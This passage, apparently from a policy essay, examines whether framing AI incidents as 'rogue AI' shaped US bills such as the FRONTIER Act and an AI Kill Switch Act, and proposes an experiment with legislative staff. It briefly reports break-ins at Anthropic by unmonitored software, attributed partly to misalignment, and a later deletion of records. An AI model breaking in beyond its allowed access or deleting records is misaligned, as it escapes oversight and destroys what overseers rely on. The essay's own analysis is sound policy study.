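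OpenAI also lobbied Congress that same week for compulsory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Some of the bills were part of a longer debate over whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a draft they had published in June. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting, but under a summary that Trahan published in November, stricter state laws would remain, Broadband Breakfast reported. In October, Trahan also proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

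### Separating the frame from the event

A break-in at a well-known company by unmonitored software would have alarmed Congress under almost any description. To show that the description affected the response, a researcher would need cases where the same event was described differently.

Anthropic came close to providing a test of whether framing drives the political response. In July it described its three break-ins as mostly an operational failure, and on 31 August it added misalignment as a cause. If framing does drive the response, pressure on Anthropic should have risen after the change. But Coxon resigned eight days later, and the day after that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in and the deletion of records, so any later rise in pressure could be due to those events.

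Drafts of bills are a more promising source of evidence. If a sponsor rewrote a bill's triggers or penalties in the days after headlines about rogue models, before new facts came out, that would be decent evidence that the framing had shaped those provisions. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to be evidence against such an effect, because the main provisions that Broadband Breakfast described in November match those in the 13 July draft.

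It would be better still to run an experiment in which several hundred legislative staff read the same incident log with one of four summaries, attributing the incident to a rogue AI, a fault, misuse or negligence, and then recommend a remedy. Other groups would read the same summaries with a log of a more damaging incident. Staff would be better subjects than legislators because their opinions are less fixed. Hawley, for example, would presumably recommend liability whichever summary he read, judging by his record. If the recommendations changed with the summary, the framing would have an effect of its own, but if they changed only with the log, the difference would be due to the incident itself.
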